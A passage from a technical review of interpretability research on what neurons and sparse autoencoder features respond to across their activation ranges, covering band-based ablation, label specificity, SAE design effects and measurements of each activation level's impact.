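which is almost exactly what La Rosa and colleagues found. The assumption of independence is crude. Labels for neighbouring ranges are often similar, which would make the true figure lower. On the other hand, a neuron also failed if each label made sense by itself but two of them had nothing to do with each other, which would make it higher. Still, the calculation shows that the share could rise from 31% to about 85% even if lower ranges were no more mixed than the top one.

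Default labels complicate the count further. "Black OR Blue OR Grey" has no obvious relation to "street", but it reflects an absence of content, not a second meaning. In their weakest range, 93% of neurons had a default label, so at least that many would have failed if the judges had always counted default labels as unrelated concepts. The judges must not have counted some of them as unrelated, and the final figure depends on how many. La Rosa and colleagues call these manual judgements subjective and the percentages only an indication.

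A fairer comparison would give the same judges five labels from five random samples of a neuron's strongest activations, and five labels from its five activation ranges. Any extra disagreement in the second set would come from the difference in activation level.

The roughly 15% of neurons that passed are more informative, because they passed despite the extra chances to fail. Their labels at lower activations were related to their labels at the top. Neuron 368 is at the other extreme, with labels for windmills, closets and amusement parks in different activation ranges. We don't know how common such neurons are.

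### Biases in the middle of a class score

O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, studied the output neurons of image classifiers. These neurons need no label because each gives the score for one class. This score is a logit, the raw number the network produces before turning its scores into probabilities. They examined the lower activations to learn which other properties of an image push the score up.

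The researchers began with small synthetic images of a white square, oval or heart on a black background. They replaced 40% of the training images with ones that had squares on the left, ovals in the middle and hearts on the right. A third of the remaining images followed this rule by chance, so it held for about 60% of the training set. A network trained on this set did better on unbiased test images than one trained without the bias, so its accuracy did not reveal that it had learned to use position.

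The six images with the highest scores for "square" didn't show the bias either. They were all large squares, in no consistent position. O'Mahony and colleagues then drew six images at random from around the point where the score changes sign. Three showed other shapes on the left, where the rule had put the squares. One showed a square on the left, and the other two showed squares elsewhere. Six images are very few, though the same pattern appeared in a network trained with a much stronger bias.

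A likely explanation is that position influenced the score less than shape and size did. Position hardly affects an image's rank when a large square fills much of it, but it can decide whether the score is above or below zero if the shape is less clear. The effect of a weak cue like position is therefore visible in the middle of the range.

O'Mahony and colleagues turned this into a method for repairing classifiers, called MID (Modifying with logit Intercept Data). In one test, a network had to tell blonde people from everyone else in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blonde men, so a network can do well by associating blonde hair with women.

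The method has four steps:

1. Train a classifier in the usual way.
2. For each class, select the images with scores closest to zero. On CelebA the researchers took 2,000 per class, or 3,839 different photographs after removing duplicates.
3. Remove images that seem to have wrong labels, then group the rest by their activations in the second-to-last layer. A vision-language model disputed 1,679 of the CelebA labels, which left 2,160 photographs in three groups.
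4. Have a person look at some images from each group, choose the groups on which the network has no good excuse for being unsure, and retrain only the last layer on a mixture that includes them.

One of the three CelebA groups contained photographs with odd lighting or other peculiarities, and another contained women with hair between blonde and brown. A person might also hesitate over the images in these two groups. The third contained clearly blonde people with short hair or a large chin, many of them men, and the researchers chose this group for retraining.

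They measured worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever combination of class and irrelevant attribute the network handles worst. On CelebA, it rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. Waterbirds is a set of composite pictures in which most land birds appear against land and most water birds against water. On this set, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 97.3%. GEORGE, the closest competing method that also needs no labels for the irrelevant attribute, reached a worst-group accuracy of 53.7% on CelebA and 76.2% on Waterbirds.

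When O'Mahony and colleagues skipped the second step and grouped all the CelebA photographs, no group revealed the bias. The much larger number of photographs that the network had learned well hid the blonde men. This is the best evidence that the middle of the range mattered.

But a logit near zero differs from other middling activations because it marks an image near the classifier's decision boundary, where the classifier is more likely to make mistakes. The selected photographs made up 2.4% of the CelebA training set but included 55% of the network's errors. In the same comparison, Just Train Twice, a method that gives extra weight to images on which a first network did badly, reached 81.1% on CelebA and 86.7% on Waterbirds, although it used attribute labels to tune its settings. Much of MID's benefit may therefore come from finding hard cases, which other methods can also do. Neurons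 in hidden layers have no decision boundary, and O'Mahony and colleagues leave them to future work. MID also relies on a person to recognise a bias, and the biases in these two benchmarks are well known.

### Bands of activation in language models

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) went further in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* and claimed that, in language models, each concept has its own part of a neuron's activation range. They studied neurons in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, mostly in the second-to-last layer. Their concepts were the classes of standard datasets, such as AG-News, which sorts news stories into World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. They recorded each neuron's activations on all the texts in each class.

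The activations for a single class usually formed a roughly Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. In Llama, between 91% and nearly 100% of neurons, depending on the dataset, stayed within 10 percentage points of a Gaussian's cumulative curve. Different classes often had different averages. Haider and colleagues therefore gave each concept $c$ a band on each neuron $j$ in layer $l$,

$$AR(l,j,c)=[\mu-\tau\sigma,\ \mu+\tau\sigma]$$

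where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's activation on texts about $c$, and $\tau$ sets the width. They used $\tau=2.5$, which covers about 98.8% of a Gaussian. Their name for the approach is NeuronLens.

To show what changes along a band, ten texts were taken from each of its lower edge, mean and upper edge. Near the mean of the Sci/Tech band on neuron 1525 in Llama, the texts were about microprocessors. Near the upper edge, they were more about business, including flat-rate prices for Wi-Fi and a rise in a phone company's shares. Neuron 2587 had the reverse pattern in its Business band, with stories about share trading and earnings near the mean and about chip designers and database software near the upper edge.

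The descriptions of the lower edges are less convincing. A language model chose them after being given the class names and the part of the band each set of texts came from. It described the lower edge of both bands as a mixture of World and Sports. The sporting content included a report on genetically altered mice that could run like marathon racers, for neuron 1525, and a story about the fashion company Coach joining a stock index, under a headline that punned on its name, for neuron 2587. A judge without information about the texts' positions would have provided a better test.

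#### Changing a neuron only within a band

Haider and colleagues then tried to remove one class at a time from each model. They selected the neurons with the largest average activation on the class, ignoring sign, and compared two interventions. One set the selected neurons to zero on every text, while the other set a neuron to zero only when its activation fell within the target class's band. A precise intervention would ruin the model's accuracy on the target class without affecting its accuracy on the other classes.

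| Model and dataset | Target class, whole neurons | Target class, band only | Other classes, whole neurons | Other classes, band only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | −99.2 | −98.6 | −91.2 | −66.3 |
| Llama, AG-News | −93.4 | −93.5 | −66.0 | −48.4 |
| Llama, Emotions | −79.5 | −79.7 | −69.6 | −59.4 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | −81.0 | −78.2 | −15.4 | −1.5 |
| BERT, AG-News | −27.1 | −26.1 | +1.2 | +1.3 |

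*Changes in accuracy, in percentage points.*

The largest reduction in side effects was 25 points, for Llama on DBPedia-14, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 categories. Even there, Llama lost two thirds of its accuracy on the classes the intervention was supposed to spare. GPT-2 came much closer to a precise removal. Using bands also harmed Llama's general language modeling less than zeroing whole neurons did. With AG-News classes removed, its perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) on Wikipedia text rose from 7.0 to 12.8 when whole neurons were zeroed and to 8.0 with bands.

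The way the comparison is set up almost guarantees that bands do better. A band covers nearly all of the target class's activations, so zeroing the band has nearly the same effect on texts from that class as zeroing the whole neuron. On other texts, zeroing the band leaves activations outside it unchanged. The reduction in side effects therefore mainly reflects how often other texts' activations fall outside the band. Some reduction is likely whenever classes have different distributions, even if some classes have no band of their own.

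The width of the band matters in a similar way. On AG-News, GPT-2's accuracy on the target class declined smoothly as the band widened, from 90% at $\tau=0.3$ to 61% at $\tau=2.4$. Between $\tau=2.4$ and $\tau=4.5$ it hardly changed, but accuracy on the other classes fell from 93% to 88%, because the band already covered the target class and widening it only caught more of the other texts.

Haider and colleagues repeated the test with concepts much smaller than a news category, including pronouns, brackets and punctuation marks. Removing "they" from Llama's predictions lowered accuracy on other pronouns by 40 points with whole neurons and by 9 with bands, so the advantage of bands isn't limited to dataset classes.

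How well a neuron's activations separate the classes depends on the layer. In the tenth of GPT-2's 12 layers, band masking for one emotion class lowered the other classes' scores by 40 points, compared with 8 for whole-neuron masking, though it also removed far more of the target. Haider and colleagues chose the second-to-last layer for most of their tests partly because side effects were smaller late in the network. In GPT-2's early layers, the curves for different classes largely overlapped, and they began to separate only around layers 5 and 6. BERT and GPT-2 had also been trained on these classification tasks. A layer just before the answer has to separate the classes somehow, so separate curves there are weaker evidence of how a model represents concepts in general.

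#### How separate are the bands?

Even if a neuron's activations form a bell-shaped curve for every class, the curves may overlap. Haider and colleagues compared classes in pairs and found that the amount of overlap varied widely. In BERT, 86% of comparisons on DBPedia-14 had less than 25% overlap. In Llama, 18% of comparisons on AG-News had less than 25% overlap and 28% had more than 75%. On Emotions, the figures for Llama were 4% and 42%. They acknowledge that their method can't fully separate the concepts in a polysemantic neuron.

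Bands overlap even more than the curves do because they extend far into the tails. Two bands with $\tau=2.5$ and the same $\sigma$ are separate only if their means are more than five standard deviations apart. If the means are two standard deviations apart, 69% of one class's activations fall within the other's band, and if they are one standard deviation apart, 93% do.

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, measured the separation between classes in another model, Gemma 2 2B. Their score is 0 if a neuron has the same distribution of activations for every class and 1 if the distributions never overlap. The average for ordinary neurons was between 0.31 and 0.41 on five datasets, and SAE features scored higher. If the activations for two classes formed equally wide bell curves, scores of that size would mean that their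 averages were about one standard deviation apart or less. The most active neurons may separate classes better, since Haider and colleagues saw less overlap among them, but a typical neuron doesn't have a distinct activation range for each class.

Overlapping distributions call for probabilities. Fereidouni and colleagues estimate how likely the target concept $c$ is at each activation $x$, treating all $k$ concepts as equally common beforehand:

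$$\pi_c(x)=\frac{p(x\mid c)}{\sum_{m=1}^{k}p(x\mid c_m)}$$

This is the input-side curve for a neuron, with dataset classes as the concepts. The method replaces $x$ with $(1-\pi_c(x))\,x$ when $x$ is within 2.5 standard deviations of the concept's mean. An activation that occurs almost only with the target concept drops nearly to zero, and one that is equally common for four concepts loses a quarter of its value. Of the methods compared, this one raised perplexity the least and remained competitive at removing the concept. It keeps the useful part of the band idea, that a neuron should be treated differently at different activations, without assuming that the bands are separate.

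### Many meanings at many levels, or one meaning by degrees

A neuron that responds to something different below its highest activations may have several meanings or only one. Neuron 455 in ResNet18 seems to have one meaning, because its labels all concern streets and become more specific as activation rises. A label based on such a neuron's highest activations is too narrow but still identifies the general subject. Neuron 368 seems to have many meanings across its activation range, and a reader could not infer its response to closets from a label for windmills.

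A neuron can also respond to different meanings at the same activation level. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons*, a 2025 paper on a "null-calibrated polysemanticity index", the image patches that most strongly activated one neuron fell into two visually distinct groups of roughly equal size. Splitting that neuron's activation range would not separate them. *NeuronScope* (2026) groups the texts that activate a language-model neuron by content. This can separate meanings at the same level but doesn't by itself show the level at which each occurs, so a full description needs to group inputs by both content and activation level.

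Concepts vary in how strongly they are present in an input, which is one reason to doubt that many neurons keep a separate activation level for each meaning. Suppose clear pictures of windmills activate a neuron at 8 and clear pictures of closets at 4. A small or half-hidden windmill may well activate it at 4 too, so later layers would need information from other neurons to distinguish it from a closet.

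Researchers could test whether a neuron's lower activations are weaker responses to the same concept. They could take an input that strongly activates the neuron, gradually weaken the concept in it, and compare the results with the texts or images usually found at each activation level. If fading a street out of an image lowers the activation through the levels where the neuron usually responds to buildings and sky, a single graded response could account for all of them. If even the clearest picture of a closet never raises the activation above 4, the neuron probably responds to closets at a separate level.

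The shift on neuron 1525 from microprocessors to Wi-Fi prices may mean that the neuron responds to two subjects at different activation levels. It may also mean that the neuron responds to one subject, the technology industry, which AG-News divides between two classes. AG-News gives each story exactly one class, so a story about the price of a technology has to be labeled as either technology or business.

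## What do sparse autoencoder features respond to when they fire weakly?

In most of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features that researchers have measured, the concept a feature is named for becomes rarer as activation falls, and near zero most firings may have no visible connection with it. This falls short of the goal of SAEs, which is to obtain units with one meaning each, so that a feature responds to the same concept whether it fires weakly or strongly. Weak firings are still far from random, and a second meaning is only one of several possible explanations for them.

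### Arabic script at every level

A program can easily check which script a text uses because Unicode assigns each script its own blocks of characters. Bricken and colleagues used this to examine the Arabic-script feature in their one-layer model over the feature's whole activation range. A program estimated how much more likely each token was in Arabic-script text than in text generally, so nobody had to read and judge the examples.

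Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. Its share was 25% among tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% among tokens where the activation was above 5.

Three out of four of the weakest firings were therefore on something else, but even a weak firing is considerable evidence of Arabic script, though much weaker evidence than a strong one. A token picked at random has odds of about 1 to 768 of being in Arabic script. When the feature is barely active, the odds are 1 to 3, about 256 times higher than for a random token. When its activation is above 5, they are about 38,000 times higher than for a random token.

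Bricken and colleagues also trained a second model on the same data from a different random starting point, and its SAE had a matching feature. The two features' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the second feature was more specific to Arabic at activations between 0 and 1. Some of the first feature's firings on non-Arabic text therefore seem to come from that particular training run and not from anything about Arabic.

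The researchers chose Arabic script partly because it was easy to analyse. To get a broader picture, one of them rated a sample of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. This rater divided each unit's activation range into 11 equally wide intervals and scored how well the examples in 412 of these intervals fitted an overall interpretation of the unit. The median score was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neuron intervals, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. Among features, examples from higher-activation intervals fitted the interpretation better than those from lower ones.

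### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Most concepts have no Unicode block. For a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that seemed to respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, Templeton and colleagues asked another model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate about 1,000 of its activations against the label. Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, reproduces the scale:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | The label is irrelevant to the whole passage |
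| 1 | The label is only vaguely related to the passage, or related to a part some distance away |
| 2 | The label is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to text near it |
| 3 | The label cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature were essentially all on references to the bridge, and they scored high for specificity. Scores fell at weaker activations, which included similar bridges, other tourist attractions and monuments. Three other features, for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and popular tourist attractions, also became less specific at lower activations. Templeton and colleagues chose all four features because they were straightforward to interpret, and don't present them as typical.

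#### The median firing

The same ratings also provide an argument against the label, because the feature's median firing scored as irrelevant to the bridge. A critic can accept that the feature represents the bridge at very high activations, which clamping it to ten times its maximum also supports, and still object that "Golden Gate Bridge" describes a rare extreme of what the feature does.

The way researchers display examples can hide this. The feature pages published with the study take examples from equally wide intervals of activation, but they don't give the share of firings in each. Suppose a feature's activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one tenth of the maximum. If the range up to that maximum is divided into 11 equal intervals, the lowest contains 60% of the firings and the top five together contain 0.4%. But if a page shows the same number of examples from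 each interval, 9% of them come from the lowest and 45% from the top five. Sampling the intervals equally helps readers see how a feature's meaning changes with its activation, but it is a poor way to learn what the feature usually responds to.

Burget calls such features "leaky". He would trust them only above an activation of roughly 0.3 to 0.4, and notes that few firings are that strong. He adds that a passage needs only a vague connection to score 1, so irrelevant and nearly irrelevant firings together make up a large share of the total.

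One reply to the objection is that each firing should count in proportion to its activation. This weighting doubled concept A's share in the earlier worked example. Templeton and colleagues also expect very weak activations not to mean much, and they argue that the largest ones influence behaviour most.

But weighting by activation doesn't help someone trace a computation through the model. Suppose a later feature adds up the bridge feature and a feature for positive sentiment. A middling total could come from a weak bridge activation and a strong sentiment activation, and a researcher who understands the bridge feature only at its maximum couldn't interpret that total. A concept such as deception might also have no feature of its own and appear only as weak activations of several features with other labels. The experiment on the code-error feature is some evidence against this worry, since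 changing that feature alone made the model treat a faulty program as correct.

Researchers could compromise by treating each feature as off below about half its maximum activation and interpreting only the activations above that threshold. Many tokens may then have no active feature, so the interpretations would be clear but would cover only a small part of the model's activity.

### What could the weak firings be?

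Templeton and colleagues offer five explanations for the decline in specificity. All five could be true at once, but each predicts that different texts will activate a feature weakly.

| Explanation | Expected texts at weak activations | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Activation reflects the model's confidence that the concept is present | Texts that may or may not be about the bridge | Add clues to an ambiguous text one by one, and see whether activation rises with the model's certainty |
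| The feature responds weakly to related cases | Texts clearly about something similar, such as another San Francisco landmark | Compare texts that are equally clear but differ in how close they are to the concept |
| The SAE has not separated the features properly | Texts that vary from one SAE to another | Train several SAEs on the same model and compare their weak firings |
| Directions in the model interfere with one another | Unrelated texts on which an overlapping direction is strongly active | See whether the angle between the directions predicts the weak activation, whichever SAE one uses |
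| The label is slightly wrong | Texts with something in common that the label omits | Write a new label from examples at every level and test it on fresh ones |

#### A tilted feature

An imperfect SAE can produce the observed pattern. Bricken and colleagues suggest that a feature may lie at a slight angle to the direction researchers want. Suppose the feature is tilted 10° towards an unrelated concept, and that either concept can have a strength of up to 10. At full strength, the intended concept activates the feature at $10\cos 10^\circ \approx 9.8$, and the unrelated concept activates it at $10\sin 10^\circ \approx 1.7$. The unrelated concept can't push the activation above about 1.7 by itself, so all the errors occur at the bottom of the range.

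Interference gives the same result. If the model stores the two concepts at 80° to each other, a feature perfectly aligned with the first will still have an activation of 1.7 when only the second is present. We therefore can't tell from falling specificity whether the SAE or the model is responsible. We can't tell from the matching Arabic features either, because they came from different models as well as different SAEs. The researcher Joseph Bloom similarly suggests, in a comment on Burget's post, that leaky features may accurately measure something messy.

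*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes a probable case of interference in GPT-2. One feature usually has an activation between 14.6 and 14.8 on the first token of a text. It also fires much more weakly on many later tokens, where the researchers found no meaning in its activations. They suspect that the later tokens overlap slightly with the direction for the first position.

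#### Errors in the label

Bricken and colleagues found that a crude label can make a specific feature look unspecific. They tested a feature for DNA sequences with a program that accepted only unbroken strings of the letters A, T, C and G. At lower activations, the feature often fired on text that the program did not label as DNA. The researchers read a sample of these cases and found that nearly all of them involved DNA. In one case, the program rejected a sequence because it contained a space. In another, the feature fired on the characters that conventionally introduce a sequence, where it helped the model predict the letters that followed.

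The DNA feature's activation may also reflect confidence that the text is DNA. The feature may stay off for the first few tokens of a sequence, when the letters could still be something else, but by the end of a long sequence it is the only active feature. A better test would check whether its activation rises steadily in between.

Some weak firings may share a theme that doesn't fit into a short phrase. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) counts a feature as interpretable if a person can grasp its pattern well enough to tell activating examples from others, whether or not anyone can state its meaning succinctly. A feature could meet that standard at low activations even if every written label failed.

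### Coffee, coffins and cups of poison

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, 2026) used openly available SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B to repeat parts of Anthropic's work. They chose a feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" and wrote sentences to match each score on the Golden Gate scale. A sentence about quantum fluctuations was a 0, and one about a man sipping a cappuccino in a coffeehouse was a 3. Both the feature's maximum activation and its average nonzero activation rose with each step up the scale.

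This supports the idea that features respond weakly to related cases. One sentence in category 2 was about someone choosing a macchiato, which is clearly a coffee drink, so uncertainty about whether the sentences are about coffee is unlikely to explain the lower activations in that category.

But the researchers started with texts and measured how strongly the feature fired on them. Specificity is how often the text is about the concept when the feature fires, and the two measures can differ greatly for a rare concept. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 texts mention coffee, and the feature fires strongly on all of them. If it also fires weakly on 1% of the other texts, that adds 999 firings. Average activation would still rise with relevance, as it did in the experiment, but only 9% of the feature's firings would be on texts about coffee. Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test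 the feature on a large body of text.

They also found labels that were wrong in more basic ways. A feature in a later layer labelled "references to coffee" responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". When they clamped it to a negative value in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", which suggests that the feature concerns the token. Another feature, labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee", responded to words after "cup of" or "drank". It fired on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself.

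Other labels seem to describe only a small fraction of a feature's activity. One feature labelled as references to climate change fired on 96.67% of tokens, hardly any of which can have been about climate change, so the label must be irrelevant to nearly all of its firings. Such a feature may still be meaningful. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) argues that features active on a large share of tokens can serve a function in the model, such as tracking position in the text. Top examples are a poor guide to such a feature because its meaning may lie in how its activation varies from token to token.

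### How the design of an SAE shapes the low range

What counts as a weak activation depends partly on how researchers built the SAE. The Anthropic SAEs described so far use an L1 penalty, the second term in the training loss given earlier. The penalty depends on total activation, not on the number of active features, so a faint activation adds little to it, and a hundred features at 0.1 add as much as one feature at 10.

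The penalty also distorts their size. Take one feature with a decoder direction of length 1, and let $a$ be the activation that would best rebuild the model's state. Training minimises

$$(a-f)^2+\lambda f$$

which is lowest at $f=a-\lambda/2$, or at zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda=2$, an activation that should be 10 becomes 9, and one that should be 2 becomes 1. The weaker activation loses half its size and the stronger one only a tenth. Gao and colleagues confirmed the shrinkage by holding a trained decoder fixed and adjusting the nonzero activations to improve the reconstruction. In SAEs with an L1 penalty, the activations tended to rise.

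Newer designs remove small activations outright. JumpReLU sets a positive threshold $\theta$ and replaces any value below it with zero:

$$J_\theta(x)=x\cdot\mathbf{1}(x>\theta)$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token and sets the others to zero, so its cut-off changes from token to token. A feature with an activation of 2 before this step is set to zero if $k$ other features exceed 2. Whether a feature fires weakly therefore depends on which other concepts are present, as well as on how strongly its own concept is present.

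Gao and colleagues found that TopK made randomly chosen firings easier to interpret. They summarised each feature's firings as a set of token patterns and tested the patterns on further text. The patterns covered more than 1.5 times as large a share of firings for TopK features as for features from an L1 SAE of the same size and similar sparsity. When a pattern matched, TopK features fired only slightly less often, at more than 0.9 times the L1 rate. The researchers still judged that many random firings mixed meanings, especially in their SAEs for GPT-4.

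#### Does clamping remove noise?

The earlier worked example shows why better specificity doesn't tell us what weak firings respond to. If we set that feature's 8,000 weak firings to zero, 1,096 of the remaining 2,000 involve concept A, so specificity rises from 19% to 55%. But the feature no longer fires on 800 tokens with A, which is 42% of the tokens with A that it used to fire on. These figures would be the same whether the other 7,200 deleted firings were noise, related concepts or a second meaning.

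Templeton and colleagues report that setting small activations to zero can improve specificity without greatly increasing the SAE's reconstruction error, which is some independent evidence that weak firings carry little information. However, reconstruction error is a lenient test because it depends on squared activation. In the worked example, weak firings make up 80% of all firings. If every firing had the average activation for its level, they would account for 43% of total activation but only 12% of squared activation, so removing them would do little harm to the reconstruction even if they carried information. Removing them could still change the model's output.

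In at least one case, the lost activity probably carried information. Gao and colleagues describe a GPT-2 feature that is active on about 40% of tokens and becomes more active later in the text, so its low values presumably indicate earlier positions. They think the feature would fire more often if TopK didn't cut off those low values.

### Are SAE features better separated than neurons?

An imperfectly specific feature can still be a great improvement on a neuron. Fereidouni and colleagues compared features and neurons using the separability score described earlier, which is higher when a unit's activations for different concepts overlap less.

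| Units in Gemma 2 2B | Parts of speech | News topics | Emotions | Encyclopedia categories | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| SAE with about 16,000 features | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| SAE with about 65,000 features | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

The advantage of SAE features held on every dataset and was greater for the larger SAE. An SAE for a version of DeepSeek-R1 also beat that model's neurons on all five datasets. At a given size, SAEs with fewer active features per token did better.

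But the score's definition favours SAEs, because any unit that is active for only one concept automatically gets the maximum score of 1. SAE features can benefit from this rule because they are usually off, while neurons in these models can't because they are active on every input. If 40% of an SAE's features fired for only one news topic and the rest scored 0.4, hardly better than neurons, the average would be 0.64, nearly the smaller SAE's score on news topics. A higher average may therefore come from features that respond to one concept, from shared features with better separated activations, or from both.

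Many features are still shared between concepts. For each of four parts of speech, Fereidouni and colleagues found the 80 units with the highest average activation. About 38% of the most active neurons were common to all four lists, compared with about 18% of the most active features in the smaller SAE. When they plotted individual features, the activations for different concepts were clearly separate in some and overlapped completely in others. As with neurons, though, overlap doesn't always indicate polysemanticity, because a single subject can fall into several classes.

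The researchers' attempts to remove concepts from the model also suggest that activation levels matter in SAE features. The probability-based method described earlier removed concepts more selectively when applied to SAE features than to neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons, but setting whole units to zero favored SAE features in only 19 of 40. If a feature meant the same thing at every level, there would be less reason to treat its levels differently. The two methods also change different sets of units, so activation levels don't entirely explain the difference in results.

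### The features that contribute most

An average over all features may give a misleading picture of an SAE, because a few features account for much of its activity. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, define a feature's dominance on an input as its share of the total activation:

$$\rho_i(x)=\frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

They averaged this over inputs, ranked the features and divided them into quarters. To score a feature, they gave a language model the feature's label and three texts, one each from the low, middle and high parts of its activation distribution. The model had to order the texts by how strongly they activated the feature. Random guessing would get the order right one time in six.

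This tests whether a label predicts how strongly a feature fires, which yes-or-no scoring misses. For 80 synthetic features, Zhang and Wang compared the correct label with one that swapped the high and middle activations but covered the same inputs. Their method scored the correct label higher for all 80 features, while yes-or-no methods did so for at most 22.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the model ordered the texts perfectly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Both figures are far above chance, so labels contain some information about activation level. It is less clear how much information they contain about weak firings, because the low group may include texts on which the feature is off.

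The dominant features did worse in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference was statistically significant but small on average. Scoring an SAE only on its most dominant quarter of features would lower its score from about 63.5% to 61.8%. The effect was larger in some designs, such as BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, where accuracy was 61.5% for the most dominant quarter and 69.9% for the least dominant. Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant deficit, though Zhang and Wang think these SAEs' sparsity settings might explain this.

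Dominance compares one feature with another, so these results don't show that a given feature is less interpretable when it is more active. *From What to How* (2025) found an apparently opposite pattern in SAEs for CLIP, a model that links images and text. Components with higher peak activations tended to have clearer meanings. But it measured clarity from each component's 20 most strongly activating images, while Zhang and Wang tested labels on examples from across the activation distribution. A feature with 20 very similar images at the top and unrelated images at weaker activations could do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

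## How much of a feature's effect comes from its weaker activations?

A single strong activation usually changes the model's output more than a weak one does, which is the best argument for labelling a feature from its top-activating examples. But the very strongest activations are so rare that they add little to the feature's total effect, so a label that fits only those examples may leave most of that effect unexplained. In the one network where researchers have measured the whole range, an image classifier, most of the effect came from activations below the very top. The evidence on SAE features is less direct.

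### The argument from size

Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature is less specific at low activations, but they argue that interpreting large activations correctly matters most because those affect the model's predictions more.

This argument is nearly exact in their one-layer model, because the path from a feature's activation to the logits is almost entirely linear. A feature that raises the logit of an Arabic character by 0.5 at an activation of 1 will raise it by 5 at an activation of 10, apart from a normalisation step that rescales the result. The researchers also ablated the feature on texts from two parts of the activation range, one with activations about half as large as the other. Consistent with the argument, the feature helped to predict Arabic script in both, and helped more where it was more active.

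In a deeper model, later layers can respond to the feature nonlinearly. For example, a later neuron might activate once the feature passes 2 and then respond equally to activations of 3 and 10. Bricken and colleagues admit that for larger models they have only conjectures and heuristic arguments, such as the many linear pathways through a network. The only firm conclusion is that removing a tiny activation can have only a tiny effect, because a network's output changes continuously with its internal state. Templeton and colleagues nevertheless state without qualification that the largest activations have the most impact on the behaviour of Claude 3 Sonnet, a much deeper model.

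Even where the argument is exact, it compares one activation with another. A unit's total effect also depends on how often each level occurs.

### Weighting activations by size and frequency

An expected value plot takes both into account. For each activation level $a$, it shows

$$a\,p(a)$$

where $p(a)$ is the probability density of that level. The area under the whole curve is the unit's average activation, and the area over one part of the range is that part's contribution to the average.

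Bricken and colleagues took the idea from *Curve Detectors*, a study of neurons in the image network Inception-V1. One of these neurons responds to curves at a particular orientation. Without seeing the neuron's activations, Nick Cammarata, one of the researchers, sorted more than 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, unrelated images and curves with a clearly different orientation.

The strongest activations were reliably responses to curves, but they were too rare to see on a plot of raw frequency. The neuron fired in only 11% of cases, and usually weakly. On the expected value plot, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that made the neuron misfire. Some labelling errors are likely, because many of the images that Cammarata had not classed as curves turned out to contain subtle curves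 when analysed more closely. Bricken and colleagues drew the same plot for the Arabic-script feature and found that most of its total activation came from text in Arabic script.

The curve neuron's positive activations followed an exponential distribution. For any unit with that distribution, the strongest fraction $q$ of firings provides

$$q\,(1-\ln q)$$

of the total activation. The strongest half therefore provides 85% and the strongest 1% provides 5.6%. The top 20 of 50,000 firings, as in the earlier lighthouse example, provide about 0.4%. Weighting by size is a good reason to care less about the weakest firings, but it gives almost no support to a label that rests on the top 20 alone.

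The plot also assumes that an activation's effect is proportional to its size, which is what Anthropic's argument is meant to establish. *Curve Detectors* mentions max pooling as a case where this assumption fails. In max pooling, an image network passes on only the highest value from each small region, so the lower values have no effect. To test how well the assumption holds in practice, researchers have to remove activations and measure what changes.

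### Ablating every channel of an image network

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, did this for the image classifier ResNet-50. They set one neuron to zero at a time and recorded how the network's answers changed on ImageNet's validation photographs. They define the impact of neuron $k$ on image $x$ as

$$I_k(x)=\frac{\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x)-\Delta L_k(x)}{2}$$

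Here $\Delta \mathrm{Acc}_k(x)$ is the neuron's effect on whether the network classifies the image correctly, as a fraction of all the network's correct answers. $\Delta L_k(x)$ is the neuron's effect on the loss for that image, as a fraction of the total loss. A positive effect means the neuron helps.

They then ranked the images by the neuron's average activation across each image. Top Impact is the share of the neuron's total impact that falls on the strongest fraction $\beta$ of the dataset $D$:

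$$TI_k(\beta)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{\beta|D|}\left|I_k(x_{(i)})\right|}{\sum_{x\in D}\left|I_k(x)\right|}$$

where $x_{(1)}$ is the image with the highest activation, $x_{(2)}$ the next, and so on. If every image mattered equally, the strongest 10% of images would have a Top Impact of 10%.

The table's second column gives the measured averages over all neurons. The third gives those averages divided by the share of images, and the fourth applies the exponential formula.

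| Strongest share of images | Share of total impact | Impact per image, relative to the average image | Share expected if impact were proportional to an exponentially distributed activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 times | 0.27% |
| 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 times | 1.4% |
| 2% | 10% | 5.1 times | 9.8% |
| 10% | 31% | 3.1 times | 33% |
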